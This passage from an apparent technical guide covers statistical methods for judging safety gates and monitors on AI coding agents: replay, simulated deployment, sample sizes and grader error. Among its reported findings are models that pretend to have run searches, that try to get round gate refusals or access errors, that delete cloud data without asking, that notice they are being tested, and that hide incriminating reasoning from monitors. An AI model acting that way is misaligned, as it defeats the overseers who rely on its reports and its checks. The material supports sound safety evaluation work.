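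Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen show that combining an instrument with a limit on Γ can be much more informative than using either alone. In their example, a trial offers a treatment to randomly chosen people, and 70% of them take it, compared with 30% of the others. With Γ limited to 1.6, one group's data imply that 33% to 59% of people would have the outcome if everyone took the treatment, and the other group's data imply 53% to 65%. As with the two judges, the true figure must lie in both ranges, so it is between 53% and 59%.

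| Assumptions | Range for the treatment's effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Instrument only | −11.8 to +48.2 |
| Γ of 1.6 within each group | −4.7 to +32.1 |
| Both together | +13.1 to +29.3 |

*Proxies* are recorded variables that imperfectly reflect the hidden factor. Adjusting for a single proxy leaves some of the bias, as the classifier that was right 80% of the time did for log C. *Proximal* methods estimate the remaining bias using two kinds of proxy: one that doesn't affect the outcome directly, and one that the action doesn't affect. *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) extends this approach to processes without a fixed end. For a gate, the first proxy could be how often the user paused in earlier work on the same repository, and the second could be how many outages the connected systems had in the previous month, since both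 might reflect the stakes. But together the proxies must capture every relevant variation in the hidden factor, and neither of these would show that a user had just made a backup. Bruns-Smith and Zhou point out that this requirement can't be verified. Small errors in the data can also cause large errors in the answer.

A *negative control* is an outcome that the gate can't have affected, such as whether the repository's automated tests were failing before the session began. Suppose they were failing before 20% of the risky sessions in log C and 5% of the routine ones. The analyst, who can't see which sessions were risky, would find that tests were already failing before 15% of paused sessions and 6% of the others. The pauses came later, so they can't have caused this difference. It would strongly suggest that users tended to pause in sessions that were already more dangerous, but it wouldn't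 show how large the bias in the harm rate is. Finding no difference would be reassuring only if failing tests had the same hidden causes as harm.

### Defending a choice of Γ

An analyst should report the Γ at which the conclusion changes, which Namkoong and colleagues call the design sensitivity, along with an argument about whether the hidden factor could be that strong. Ideally, the analyst should decide on a plausible Γ before calculating this threshold, which may otherwise influence the choice.

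To judge how large Γ might plausibly be, an analyst can leave out a recorded factor, such as the user's experience, and measure how much it changes the odds of the logged action. Anthropic's figures for full automatic approval in Claude Code, about 20% of sessions for new users and over 40% for experienced ones, give an odds ratio of at least 2.7. In Rosenbaum's form, the conclusion from log C changes at a Γ of about 2.5, so a hidden factor that influenced pausing as strongly as experience influences approval could be enough to overturn it. This comparison may still set Γ too low, since the hidden factor could be the main reason people pause.

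An instrument can show that a proposed Γ is too small. In Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen's example, no Γ below 1.375 is consistent with both the data and a valid instrument. An instrument can also provide an upper benchmark. For a job-training programme with randomised eligibility, *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) looks for the Γ at which the sensitivity bounds become more conservative than those from the instrument. Neither comparison shows how strong the confounder is.

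The people who made the decisions may know more than the analyst about the hidden confounding. Namkoong and colleagues recommend consulting the doctors whose choices are in the data, and a team can ask its users how often they would pause the agent before a command on a live database and before the same command on a test copy. If the users in log C had accurately answered two times in three for the live database and one time in twelve for the test copy, the analyst could have calculated the odds ratio of 22 and seen that a Γ of 2 was far too low.

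## Replaying old records with a new gate or model

In *replay*, a team runs a new gate or model on the situations in an old log. This shows what the new policy would do next in each situation, so the analyst doesn't have to infer that from how people or earlier models behaved.

Running the target policy on a logged situation, several times if necessary, gives π(a | x), the probability that it takes each action. Replay does not give m(x, a), the harm that follows, which must come from another source. For log A, replay identifies the flagged sessions and so gives the break-even rate of 4%, but not the harm rate after a pause.

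Replaying a gate is also valid only up to its first intervention in a session, so the team can count flagged sessions but not later blocks.

Replaying a gate also requires the inputs it would have had at the time. Anthropic's original classifier is easy to replay because it reads only the user's messages and the agent's commands. The newer version also checks whether a repository is public and, before some destructive commands, whether it contains uncommitted work. If the log doesn't include those facts, the team can't reproduce the gate's decisions from the log, and the repository may have changed since.

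### Scoring a gate on logged actions

The simplest replay runs a gate on recorded actions that someone has already labelled acceptable or dangerous. The error rates quoted earlier for Claude Code's gate come from such a test, which Anthropic reported in March 2026. The test used 10,000 ordinary tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions, 52 real oversteps, and 1,000 synthetic attempts, many of them disguised, to send private data to an outside destination.

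The gate has two stages. A fast filter makes a yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. A slower stage then reasons about whatever the filter flagged and makes the final decision. The intervals in the table treat each action as independent.

| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Full gate | 95% interval, full gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary calls | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% |
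| 52 real oversteps | Missed | 6.6% | 17% | 8% to 30% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4% to 7% |

The gate missed about nine of the 52 real oversteps. With so few cases, its true miss rate could be anywhere from one in twelve to nearly one in three. The slower stage reduced needless blocks from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 calls, but it also let through about five oversteps that the filter had caught. Whether that is a good trade depends partly on how often a needless block leads to harm.

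Anthropic's 52 cases may make the gate look better than it is, because they came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. Oversteps that nobody noticed are missing. In the study with paid testers, the gate missed 6 of the 143 dangerous commands that testers refused (4%), but 110 of the 910 that they approved (12%). A test using only the refused commands would therefore have understated the overall miss rate, which was 11%. The bias may be larger or smaller for the 52 real cases, since people caught some of them only later.

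Anthropic also used the 52 cases while designing the gate, for example to tune the fast filter and decide what the classifier should read. Designers usually get better results on the cases they tune on than on new ones. To deal with this problem in a later test, Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research insert synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and shared only some of them with the gate's developers. After the developers strengthened the gate, it caught about half of the withheld attacks that it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, shared and withheld, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted, so 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

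In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. It might treat a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch. Such cases are also hard for the people who label the test set, because a log doesn't show everything the user would have accepted.

A low error rate per action can still affect many sessions. If a session has 50 harmless actions and the gate has an independent 0.4% chance of blocking each one, the gate will block at least one action in about 18% of such sessions.

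The three test sets also don't show what share of blocks would be justified, because that depends on how common dangerous actions are. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the gate would stop about 8 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones in every 10,000. If one in 100 is dangerous, it would stop about 83 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. A team can estimate this share for its own work by replaying the gate on a random sample of sessions and checking every action it blocks.

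### Regenerating the next response

A new model may take actions that are not in the log, so scoring old actions is not enough to evaluate it. The team can instead have the model write its own next response to an old conversation. OpenAI introduced one such method, Deployment Simulation, in June 2026.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, keep each conversation up to that message, and delete the rest. The new model then writes the next response, and automatic graders check it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing hateful content or lying about the use of tools. The share of responses with each kind of misbehaviour is the forecast for the new model. After its release, they apply the same graders to real conversations to check the forecast.

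The method needs no importance weights, because the target policy itself generates the responses. It also avoids the confounding described earlier, because the new model's situations are drawn at random, not determined by users who choose a model for certain kinds of work. It needs no record of what happened next, because the graders can see the misbehaviour in the response. They can recognise a lie about a tool without knowing what the user did afterwards, but to judge the damage from a command they would need to know about the system it runs on.

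Williams and colleagues tested the simulation method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. They compared it with an existing OpenAI test that uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the real rate of a type of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulation method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the existing test did so in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the existing test's six errors were ties, because it detected no extremist content from any of the models and so predicted no change.

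A forecast that every rate would stay the same was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer to the real rate than this no-change forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). The result had looked more favourable to the simulation (p = 0.20) until Williams and colleagues corrected a copying error that had weakened the no-change forecast.

The simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A team can't use this pattern to decide which forecasts to trust, because the team finds out only after release which rates changed that much. Large predicted changes still deserve attention, since a no-change forecast can never predict them, but small ones may be artefacts of the method.

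According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate was 11.0, so a team relying on the forecast would have expected the rate to fall by about 85%, when it more than tripled.

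### Where the forecast errors came from

The forecasts can be wrong because the replay environment differs from the real system, or because people have different conversations with the new model than they had with the old one. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The total error is a product of two ratios:

forecast / real rate = (replay on GPT-5.2's conversations / replay on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (replay on GPT-5.4's conversations / real rate)

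GPT-5.4 writes the responses in every term. The first ratio on the right measures the effect of using the older conversations, and the second measures the effect of the replay environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main problem was generating the replayed responses with different software from the live product. They have since fixed this.

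Since the two errors can cancel, an accurate forecast doesn't prove that both were small. A team can check its replay environment by running the *current* agent on a random sample of that agent's logged sessions. If the agent proposes only half as many risky commands in replay as it did in the log, the environment is distorting its behaviour, and the results for a new agent are likely to be distorted too.

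The remaining factor of 2.5 comes from models released a few months apart, so it may not hold after a larger change in what the product can do. In the typical category, misbehaviour rates varied more over time within one release than between consecutive releases. Changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this variation, but Williams and colleagues suggest that using the most recent conversations would improve the forecasts.

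Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used much older records from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. That is fairly good for data two or three years old, but Sheahan and Carroll found that the raw errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely connected with agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it contains few situations where such failures occur. This resembles a lack of support, except that the log is missing situations rather than actions.

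### Continuing a session with simulated tools

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it finishes a response, and each result affects what it does next. Connecting an untested agent to live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues used another language model to supply the tool results. They tested this on about 120,000 recorded sessions of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent.

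The simulator could look up what happened in the original session, run commands in a copy of the code as it was at the time, search a database of past tool calls and their results, and read from network services without changing anything on them.

To measure realism, Williams and colleagues showed a judge model the real ending of a session alongside a simulated one and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these sources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. Guessing would give 50%. In later tests with a newer judge, the figure was 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to its 2026 system card (OpenAI's safety report on the model), and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra, according to that model's card. The simulated endings were still hard to recognise, but how close the result is to 50% depends on the judge as well as the simulator.

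A convincing simulation can still give the wrong harm rate. Suppose a simulator answered every risky deletion with a realistic "permission denied" message. The judge might not notice anything wrong, but no simulated session would lose data. To estimate harm, the simulator has to produce failures and successes about as often as the real system does.

OpenAI has some evidence that its simulations reproduce real rates. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding sessions, the rates of misbehaviour were roughly within the margin of error of the real ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted more severe misbehaviour than GPT-5.5 had shown, and monitoring of real use inside the company found an increase of similar size. But some of that simulation's starting points came from sessions with an almost final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the test avoided some of the usual difference between an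 old model's sessions and a new one's.

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI had it and GPT-5.6 Sol continue the same 54,218 Codex tasks. A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, or 53% fewer for Astra. Treating the counts as independent gives a 95% interval of about 30% to 69% for the reduction. Because the tasks were the same, differences between users or kinds of work can't explain the gap, though they might explain the one in Anthropic's comparison of manual approval and auto mode.

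The models' awareness of being tested could explain part of the difference, since it may make them behave more carefully than they would in real use. Astra's written reasoning showed such awareness in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had shown awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags, but this check can't exclude tasks where the awareness didn't appear in the written reasoning.

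The monitor also used the models' written reasoning to identify misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Flags may therefore have dropped partly because the monitor missed more of Astra's misbehaviour.

### Learned world models

Another way to continue a session is to train a *world model*, which learns from the log how the environment responds to actions. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* describes one for agents that work through text. The agent reads an observation, such as a web page, and chooses an action. The world model generates a numerical representation of the next observation by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Another component translates this representation into a form the agent can read, and the agent acts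 again. Other components predict the reward and when the task ends. The agent's estimated score is its average predicted reward over many runs.

Most language models generate an observation one token at a time, so an early mistake can affect the rest of it. The diffusion model avoids this by generating the whole observation together, but errors can still build up from one step to the next.

The study tested six set-ups based on question answering, science experiments, household tasks and online shopping. The correlation between the predicted and real rankings of the agents averaged 0.82, where 1 means the same order. The best of the standard estimators, self-normalised importance sampling, averaged 0.48. But five of the six set-ups had only five policies to rank, all versions of one agent with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions replaced by random ones. With five policies, a correlation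 of 0.9 means one neighbouring pair is in the wrong order, and a random ranking would do at least that well about 4% of the time. The intervals were also wide, running from −0.91 to 1 in one set-up.

A world model that correctly ranks agent variants that act at random might still fail to rank gates correctly. A gate that steps in during only 3% of sessions changes an agent's behavior much less than acting at random does.

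The study tested whether the ranking was right, not whether the scores were accurate. The scores may be inaccurate because the model steers its predictions towards observations that make the tested agent's later actions more likely. In a real system, the result of a command does not depend on what the agent will do afterwards. This steering may help with ranking, but it could distort an estimated harm rate.

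### Simulating the response to a block

Log A contains no refusals, so the team has to insert them to test a gate in simulation. In each of the 3,000 flagged sessions, it restores the situation just before the flagged command, gives the agent the gate's refusal instead of the command's output, and lets the agent continue with simulated tools. The team then grades how the session ends. This lets it observe how the agent reacts to a refusal, which it could not do by reweighting log A.

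In one of OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, each run begins just after Auto-review, the gate in Codex, has refused an action, although the test uses specially written office tasks instead of logged sessions. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying similar commands, while Astra never did. In a separate test, where the obstacle came from the environment (an "access denied" error, for example), Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. A team therefore can't assume that an agent will react to a gate as it reacts to an ordinary error, or that a new model will react as the old one did.

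Simulating the tools is harder after a refusal. If the agent makes the same call as in the original session, the simulator can return the recorded result. But a refusal forces the agent to depart from that session, and Williams and colleagues note that the original is less useful when the new session differs substantially from it. Their 49.5% figure comes from continuations without an inserted refusal, so it doesn't measure how realistic the simulation would be after one.

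The simulator also has to reproduce tool failures. Williams and colleagues observe that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. If every alternative command worked in the simulation, the agent would have less reason to try something riskier, and blocking would look safer than it is.

If the gate pauses to ask a person, the simulation must also include that person's answer. A language model playing a careful user might refuse dangerous commands far more often than Anthropic's paid testers did. It would be safer to use measured refusal rates and repeat the analysis with higher and lower rates.

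If the person approves and the pause has no other effect, the session continues as it did in the log, so the team only needs to simulate refusals. Suppose people refused 13.6% of the commands in the 120 harmful sessions of log A, as the testers did, and 3% of those in the 2,880 harmless ones. They would refuse in about 103 sessions. They would approve in about 104 of the harmful sessions, which would end in harm as they did in the log. The flagged sessions would therefore produce between 104 and 207 harms, a much narrower range than 0 to 3,000. The gate would reduce harm if fewer than about 16 of the 103 refused sessions ended in harm.

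Evaluating a gate that blocks automatically would require simulating all 3,000 sessions, and the accuracy of the result would depend on the simulator. Suppose the simulation gives a harm rate of 2.4% after a block. If this estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1.5, the median error in OpenAI's chat forecasts, the true rate would be between 1.6% and 3.6%, which is below the break-even rate of 4%. If it could be wrong by a factor of 2.5, the range would be about 1% to 6%, and the team still wouldn't know whether the gate helps. A team that already has a gate can measure this error by simulating sessions in which the gate blocked something and comparing the results with what happened. With log A, the team would first have to block some commands in real sessions.

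## How much data a rare harm needs

A log may contain too few harms to show which policy is safer, even if it covers both policies, sessions were assigned to them at random, and every harm is labeled correctly.

### Clean records and small differences

If each of n independent sessions has a probability p of ending in harm, the chance of seeing no harm at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest harm rate that a clean record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence:

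p ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, even if none of the 150 paused sessions in log B had ended in harm, the harm rate after a pause could still have been 2%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 clean trials, while 0.1% takes 2,995 and 0.01% takes 29,956. Shorter clean records are weak evidence. For example, a model that gave harmful answers 0.1% of the time would pass all 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used safety benchmark, in 59% of tests.

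Comparing two policies takes far more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between harm rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each policy needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1 in 10,000 sessions to 1 in 20,000 takes about 470,000 sessions per policy. Those sessions would contain about 47 harms under the old policy and 24 under the new one. When harm is rare, detecting a halving takes roughly 47 harms under the old policy whatever the starting rate, so a harm that is ten times rarer needs ten times as many sessions.

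These figures assume independent sessions, but sessions from the same user or repository tend to go wrong together. Kaur applies a standard correction for this, dividing the number of records by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a group and ρ is the correlation within it. With 25 sessions per user and a correlation of 0.1, 470,000 sessions carry about as much information as 138,000 independent ones.

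In a simulation, a team can reduce the amount of data needed by giving both policies the same tasks, which removes the noise from one policy happening to get harder ones. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with networks, replays the same faults at each level of its design and counts the cases in which one level led to damage and another did not.

Discovering an unfamiliar kind of harm takes more cases than ruling out a known one. If a known harm never appears in about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its rate at roughly 1 in 230,000. But Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds, so the lowest rate they could detect was about 1 in 35,000. They also point out that a failure that happens once in 10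 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million (the chance is about 10%).

### What importance weights add

When harm is rare, the variance of an importance sampling estimate is roughly E[w²Y]/n. Running the target policy directly would give a variance of about V(π)/n. The first variance divided by the second is roughly the average weight of the harmful sessions that the target policy would produce.

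In log B, the estimate for always pausing uses 60 harms with a weight of 20 and 80 with a weight of 1, so the average weight is about 9. The log's 100,000 sessions are therefore about as informative about the gate's harm rate as 11,000 sessions with the gate switched on. That number is much lower than the effective sample size of 64,000 calculated earlier, which ignored where the harms were.

Weighting can't make a record with no harm stronger evidence either. To show that fewer than 0.1% of pauses end in harm, the team would need 2,995 paused sessions without any harm. At log B's pause rate, collecting them would take about 60,000 flagged sessions, or 2 million sessions in total. With three flagged steps per session, as in the earlier example, the agent would pause at all three in only about one of every 8,000 flagged sessions.

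### A guaranteed limit from weighted outcomes

Standard errors are unreliable when the weights are very uneven. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) instead calculates a lower limit on a policy's value that holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%, for any log size. Each session has a score from 0 to 1, where higher is better. Multiplying this score by the session's importance weight gives X, and the average of X across sessions is the importance sampling estimate.

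The simplest way to get such a limit is Hoeffding's inequality. If X can't exceed b, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

value ≥ average of X − b × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

But b is the largest *possible* weighted score, even if nothing close to it ever occurs. Thomas and colleagues tested this on 100,000 sessions of the car-in-a-valley problem, each up to 20 steps long. The average weighted score was 0.191 and the largest observed was about 316, but the largest possible was over a billion. Hoeffding's inequality therefore gave a lower limit of −5,831,000 for a value that can't be below zero. An inequality that also uses the sample variance gave −129,703.

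Their solution is to cap X at a value c. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower limit for the capped average is also valid for the true value. If Z is the capped score and S² is its sample variance, the limit is

value ≥ average of Z − 7c ln(2/δ) / 3(n − 1) − √(2S² ln(2/δ) / n)

A low cap discards too much of the average, and a high one makes the second term too large. Thomas and colleagues use a twentieth of the data to choose the cap c and the rest to calculate the limit. For the car, the best cap was around 100 and the limit was 0.154, fairly close to the average of 0.191.

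The method was also tested on a simulator built from a large company's website data. The policy chose between two groups of advertisements up to 20 times per visitor. The old policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one 0.086, about 12% more. It took 2 million recorded visitors to show with 95% confidence that the new policy was better. That was feasible for a site with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, but *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) concludes that the method needs too much data for fields such as robotics.

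To use this method for harm, a team should score harm-free sessions 1 and harmful ones 0. Capping and missing support can then only make the policy look worse, so the limit is valid even for log A, though it is useless there. For log B, the formula gives an upper limit of about 960 harms per 100,000 sessions for always pausing. An exact binomial calculation using only the 150 paused sessions gives a much tighter limit, but it still allows a harm rate of up to 5.1% after a pause, which is above the break-even rate of about 4%.

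### Switching only when the limit is good enough

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses the limit to decide whether to replace the old policy. Its method uses a fifth of the data to choose one candidate policy and the rest to calculate a lower limit on that candidate's value. If the limit is at least as high as a baseline, such as the old policy's value, the candidate replaces the old policy. Otherwise the method returns "No Solution Found" and the old policy stays. A candidate worse than the baseline can pass only if the limit is higher than the candidate's true value, which happens with probability at most δ.

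Testing more than one candidate raises the chance of approving a useless one. With δ at 5%, a team that tested 20 useless gates on independent data could have up to a 64% chance of approving at least one.

The rule often leaves a team with too little evidence because it guards only against adopting a gate that doesn't work. Suppose a team with 150 random pauses adopts the gate if the upper limit on the harm rate after a pause is below 4%. To meet that limit, at most one of the 150 sessions can end in harm. If pausing had no effect, the team would adopt the gate about 1.6% of the time. But if pausing halved the harm rate to 2%, the team would adopt it only about 20% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 500 pauses, or 10,000 flagged sessions at log B's pause rate.

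Thomas and colleagues found similar caution. With 50 recorded sessions of the car problem, the rule never changed the policy. Across all their experiments, it wrongly approved a policy less than 0.6% of the time, although they had allowed 5%. They also tried limits based on a t-test or resampling, which need fewer sessions but can exceed the allowed error rate.

Like the method used to revise the bail scores, this rule would leave an agent without a gate until the evidence for one was strong. A team worried about this could instead require strong evidence for going without a gate, or set a maximum harm rate that the old policy also has to meet.

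Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, applied a rule with fixed thresholds to two gates that refuse risky commands and let the agent try again. The rule approved a gate only if one-sided 95% limits put harm at no more than 25% and task success at no less than 37%. A log of 7,200 sessions without a gate couldn't show whether either gate met those thresholds. The harm rate could have been from 24% to 35% under the first gate and from 10% to 45% under the second.

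But Zhao and colleagues had saved the state of the test environment before each risky command, so they could rerun only the sessions that each gate would have interrupted. The reruns gave a harm rate of 27.9% for the first gate, which the rule rejected, and 15.8% for the second, which it approved. Live tests led to the same decisions. The reruns took half as many calls to the agent as a live test large enough to reach both decisions reliably.

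They also derive the smallest average number of reruns that any valid test needs. For a 5% error rate and an 80% chance of approving a good gate, it is

kl(0.8, 0.05) / kl(h, h*)

where kl(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures how easily data can distinguish two rates, h is the harm rate after the gate steps in, and h* is the break-even rate minus any error in restoring the saved state. If log A had saved states and pausing led to 2% harm, the team would need at least 300 reruns, compared with about 19,000 sessions in a live test that ignored the log. If restoring a session could shift its harm rate by one percentage point, the minimum would rise to about 980. With a possible shift of two points, no number of reruns would be enough.

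### When the average hides a disaster

A harm rate counts a deleted test file and a deleted customer database equally if both qualify as harm. Averaging the losses can also mislead. If, in 100,000 sessions, one policy causes 1,000 losses of $1 and another causes a single loss of $1,000, both average one cent per session.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average of the worst outcomes, for example the worst 0.1%. Here those are the worst 100 sessions, which lose an average of $1 each under the first policy and $10 under the second. If the team records only whether harm occurred, and not how bad it was, CVaR depends only on the harm rate and adds no information.

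To estimate such measures from another policy's log, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, first estimate the whole distribution of outcomes. For each possible loss t, the estimated share of sessions that lose no more than t is

F̂(t) = (1/n) × Σ wᵢ × [1 if lossᵢ ≤ t, otherwise 0]

The analyst can then calculate the average, variance or CVaR from this one distribution, and the error guarantees hold for all of them at once. Huang and colleagues also give a doubly robust version, and *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) covers sessions with several decisions.

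The guarantee weakens as the estimate focuses on a smaller share of the worst sessions. For the worst share α of sessions, the error bound is 1/α times as large as for the average over all sessions. For the worst 1%, it is 100 times as large. Because the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of records, matching the guarantee for the average would take 10,000 times as many records.

No estimator can measure a disaster missing from the log. By the rule of three, 100,000 sessions without a $1,000 loss are still compatible with as many as one such loss per 33,000 sessions. Losses at that rate would cost an average of three cents per session, three times the average in the example.

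### Errors in the labels

A team with hundreds of thousands of sessions will usually have a model label the harms. The grader's *sensitivity* is the share of harmful sessions it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless sessions it passes. With a true harm rate h, the measured rate is

measured rate = sensitivity × h + (1 − specificity) × (1 − h)

If the true harm rate is 0.01%, and the grader catches every harm but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless sessions, the measured rate is about 0.11%. Halving the true rate lowers the measured rate only to 0.105%. Detecting that change would take about 6.8 million sessions per policy, compared with 470,000 if the grader made no false flags.

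The standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, solves the formula for h. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes it as

h = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In practice, the team has to estimate both error rates from a calibration set of sessions that people have also labelled (*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, 2025). For a rare harm, this set has to be very large. If people checked 10,000 harmless sessions and the grader had flagged 10 of them, its false alarm rate could be between about 0.05% and 0.18%. The corrected harm rate would then range from below zero to about 0.06%, six times the true rate. Estimating the false alarm rate to within 0.005 percentage points would take about 1.5 million checked sessions.

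In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one film catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative, which is impossible for a rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction is also unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because its denominator is then close to zero.

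It often takes less work to have people check everything the grader flags. In 100,000 sessions, this grader would flag about 110, of which 10 would be real harms. Checking them removes the false alarms but doesn't find the harms the grader missed, and there can be many of those. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for transaction agents with a sensitivity of only about 20%, and warns that a measured rate near zero is then weak evidence of the true rate. With such a grader, finding no harms in n sessions gives an upper bound on the harm rate of 15/n instead of 3/n.

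The correction also assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rate in the calibration set as in the rest of the data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) calls this plausible but untested for its own grader, which had to judge comparisons of a kind its calibration set lacked. A gate could easily break the assumption, because transcripts with refusals look different from those without. A team should therefore calibrate the grader separately for each policy, but that leaves fewer labels for each one. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) did this with 48 labelled cases per condition. The measured difference between the two conditions fell from 11.3 percentage points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7.

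### Looking where harm is likely

In *stratified sampling*, the team divides the log into groups by risk, checks a larger share of the sessions in the riskier groups, and weights each checked session by one over its chance of selection.

Suppose a log has a million sessions, 100 of them harmful, and people can check 10,000. A simple random sample would contain one harmful session on average. But if a risk score puts 80 of the harmful sessions among the 10,000 riskiest, people could check 5,000 of those and 5,000 of the others, both chosen at random. They would find about 40 harmful sessions in the risky group and give each a weight of 2, because they checked half of that group. This gives a good estimate of the 80.

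Harms in the remaining 990,000 sessions are harder to estimate. The sample of 5,000 from this group would contain no harm about 90% of the time, and the estimate would then miss the other 20 harms. If the sample did contain one, that harm would count as 198. Even a sample with no harms would be consistent with up to about 590 harms in this group, so the method works well only if the risk score misses very few harms.

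A team that can generate new responses can also make harmful ones more common. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, sample answers from it, and weight them by how likely the original model was to give them. Importance sampling needs less data here because the researchers choose a logging policy that produces more harm. With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling, and about 500 samples were enough to measure a probability near 1 in 10,000. To guarantee support, they mix the two models or switch from one to the other partway through an answer.

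This approach suits text that does no damage until someone acts on it. For an agent's commands, it would require a sandbox.

All of these methods start from situations that somebody recorded or wrote. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations to find rarer failures, but note that this would not reveal risks from new abilities that old conversations don't bring out. If an agent gains the ability to send payments and no logged session involved one, every payment has a selection probability of zero, and reweighting the logged sessions can't correct for that.

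## Adding randomisation to the logs

If a team can still change how its system runs, it can occasionally choose at random whether the gate acts. As in log B, the new records have support, and no hidden confounder can influence the random choice.

Randomisation would also correct the bias in log C, where pausing looked harmful because users mostly paused risky sessions. Suppose the team forces a pause in a random 5% of the 3,000 flagged sessions, whatever the user would have chosen. Those 150 sessions would include about 30 risky ones and 120 routine ones, the same mix as in the whole group, and about 3 would end in harm. Scaled up to all 3,000 sessions, that gives the true figure of 60 harms for always pausing, whereas the estimate from users' own choices was 165. The team has to record forced pauses separately from chosen ones, because combining them would bring back the confounding.

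### Stripe's fraud gate

The payments company Stripe used this method on a gate that blocks suspicious card payments. Michael Manapat's 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, describes a version that blocks every payment with a fraud score above 50. As with any running gate, Stripe couldn't see the outcomes of what it blocked, so it couldn't tell how many of its blocks were correct or what a higher threshold would do. Manapat had explained in an earlier talk that new models were also worse, because they learned mainly about the kinds of fraud that the old one missed.

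Stripe's remedy was to let through a small random share of the payments it would otherwise have blocked. In Manapat's invented figures, 100,000 of a million payments score above 50, and the company lets 5% of them proceed. Of these 5,000 payments, 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each represents 20 frauds, so there are about 80,000 above the threshold. Another 10,000 frauds score below it, so the gate catches about 89% of all fraud.

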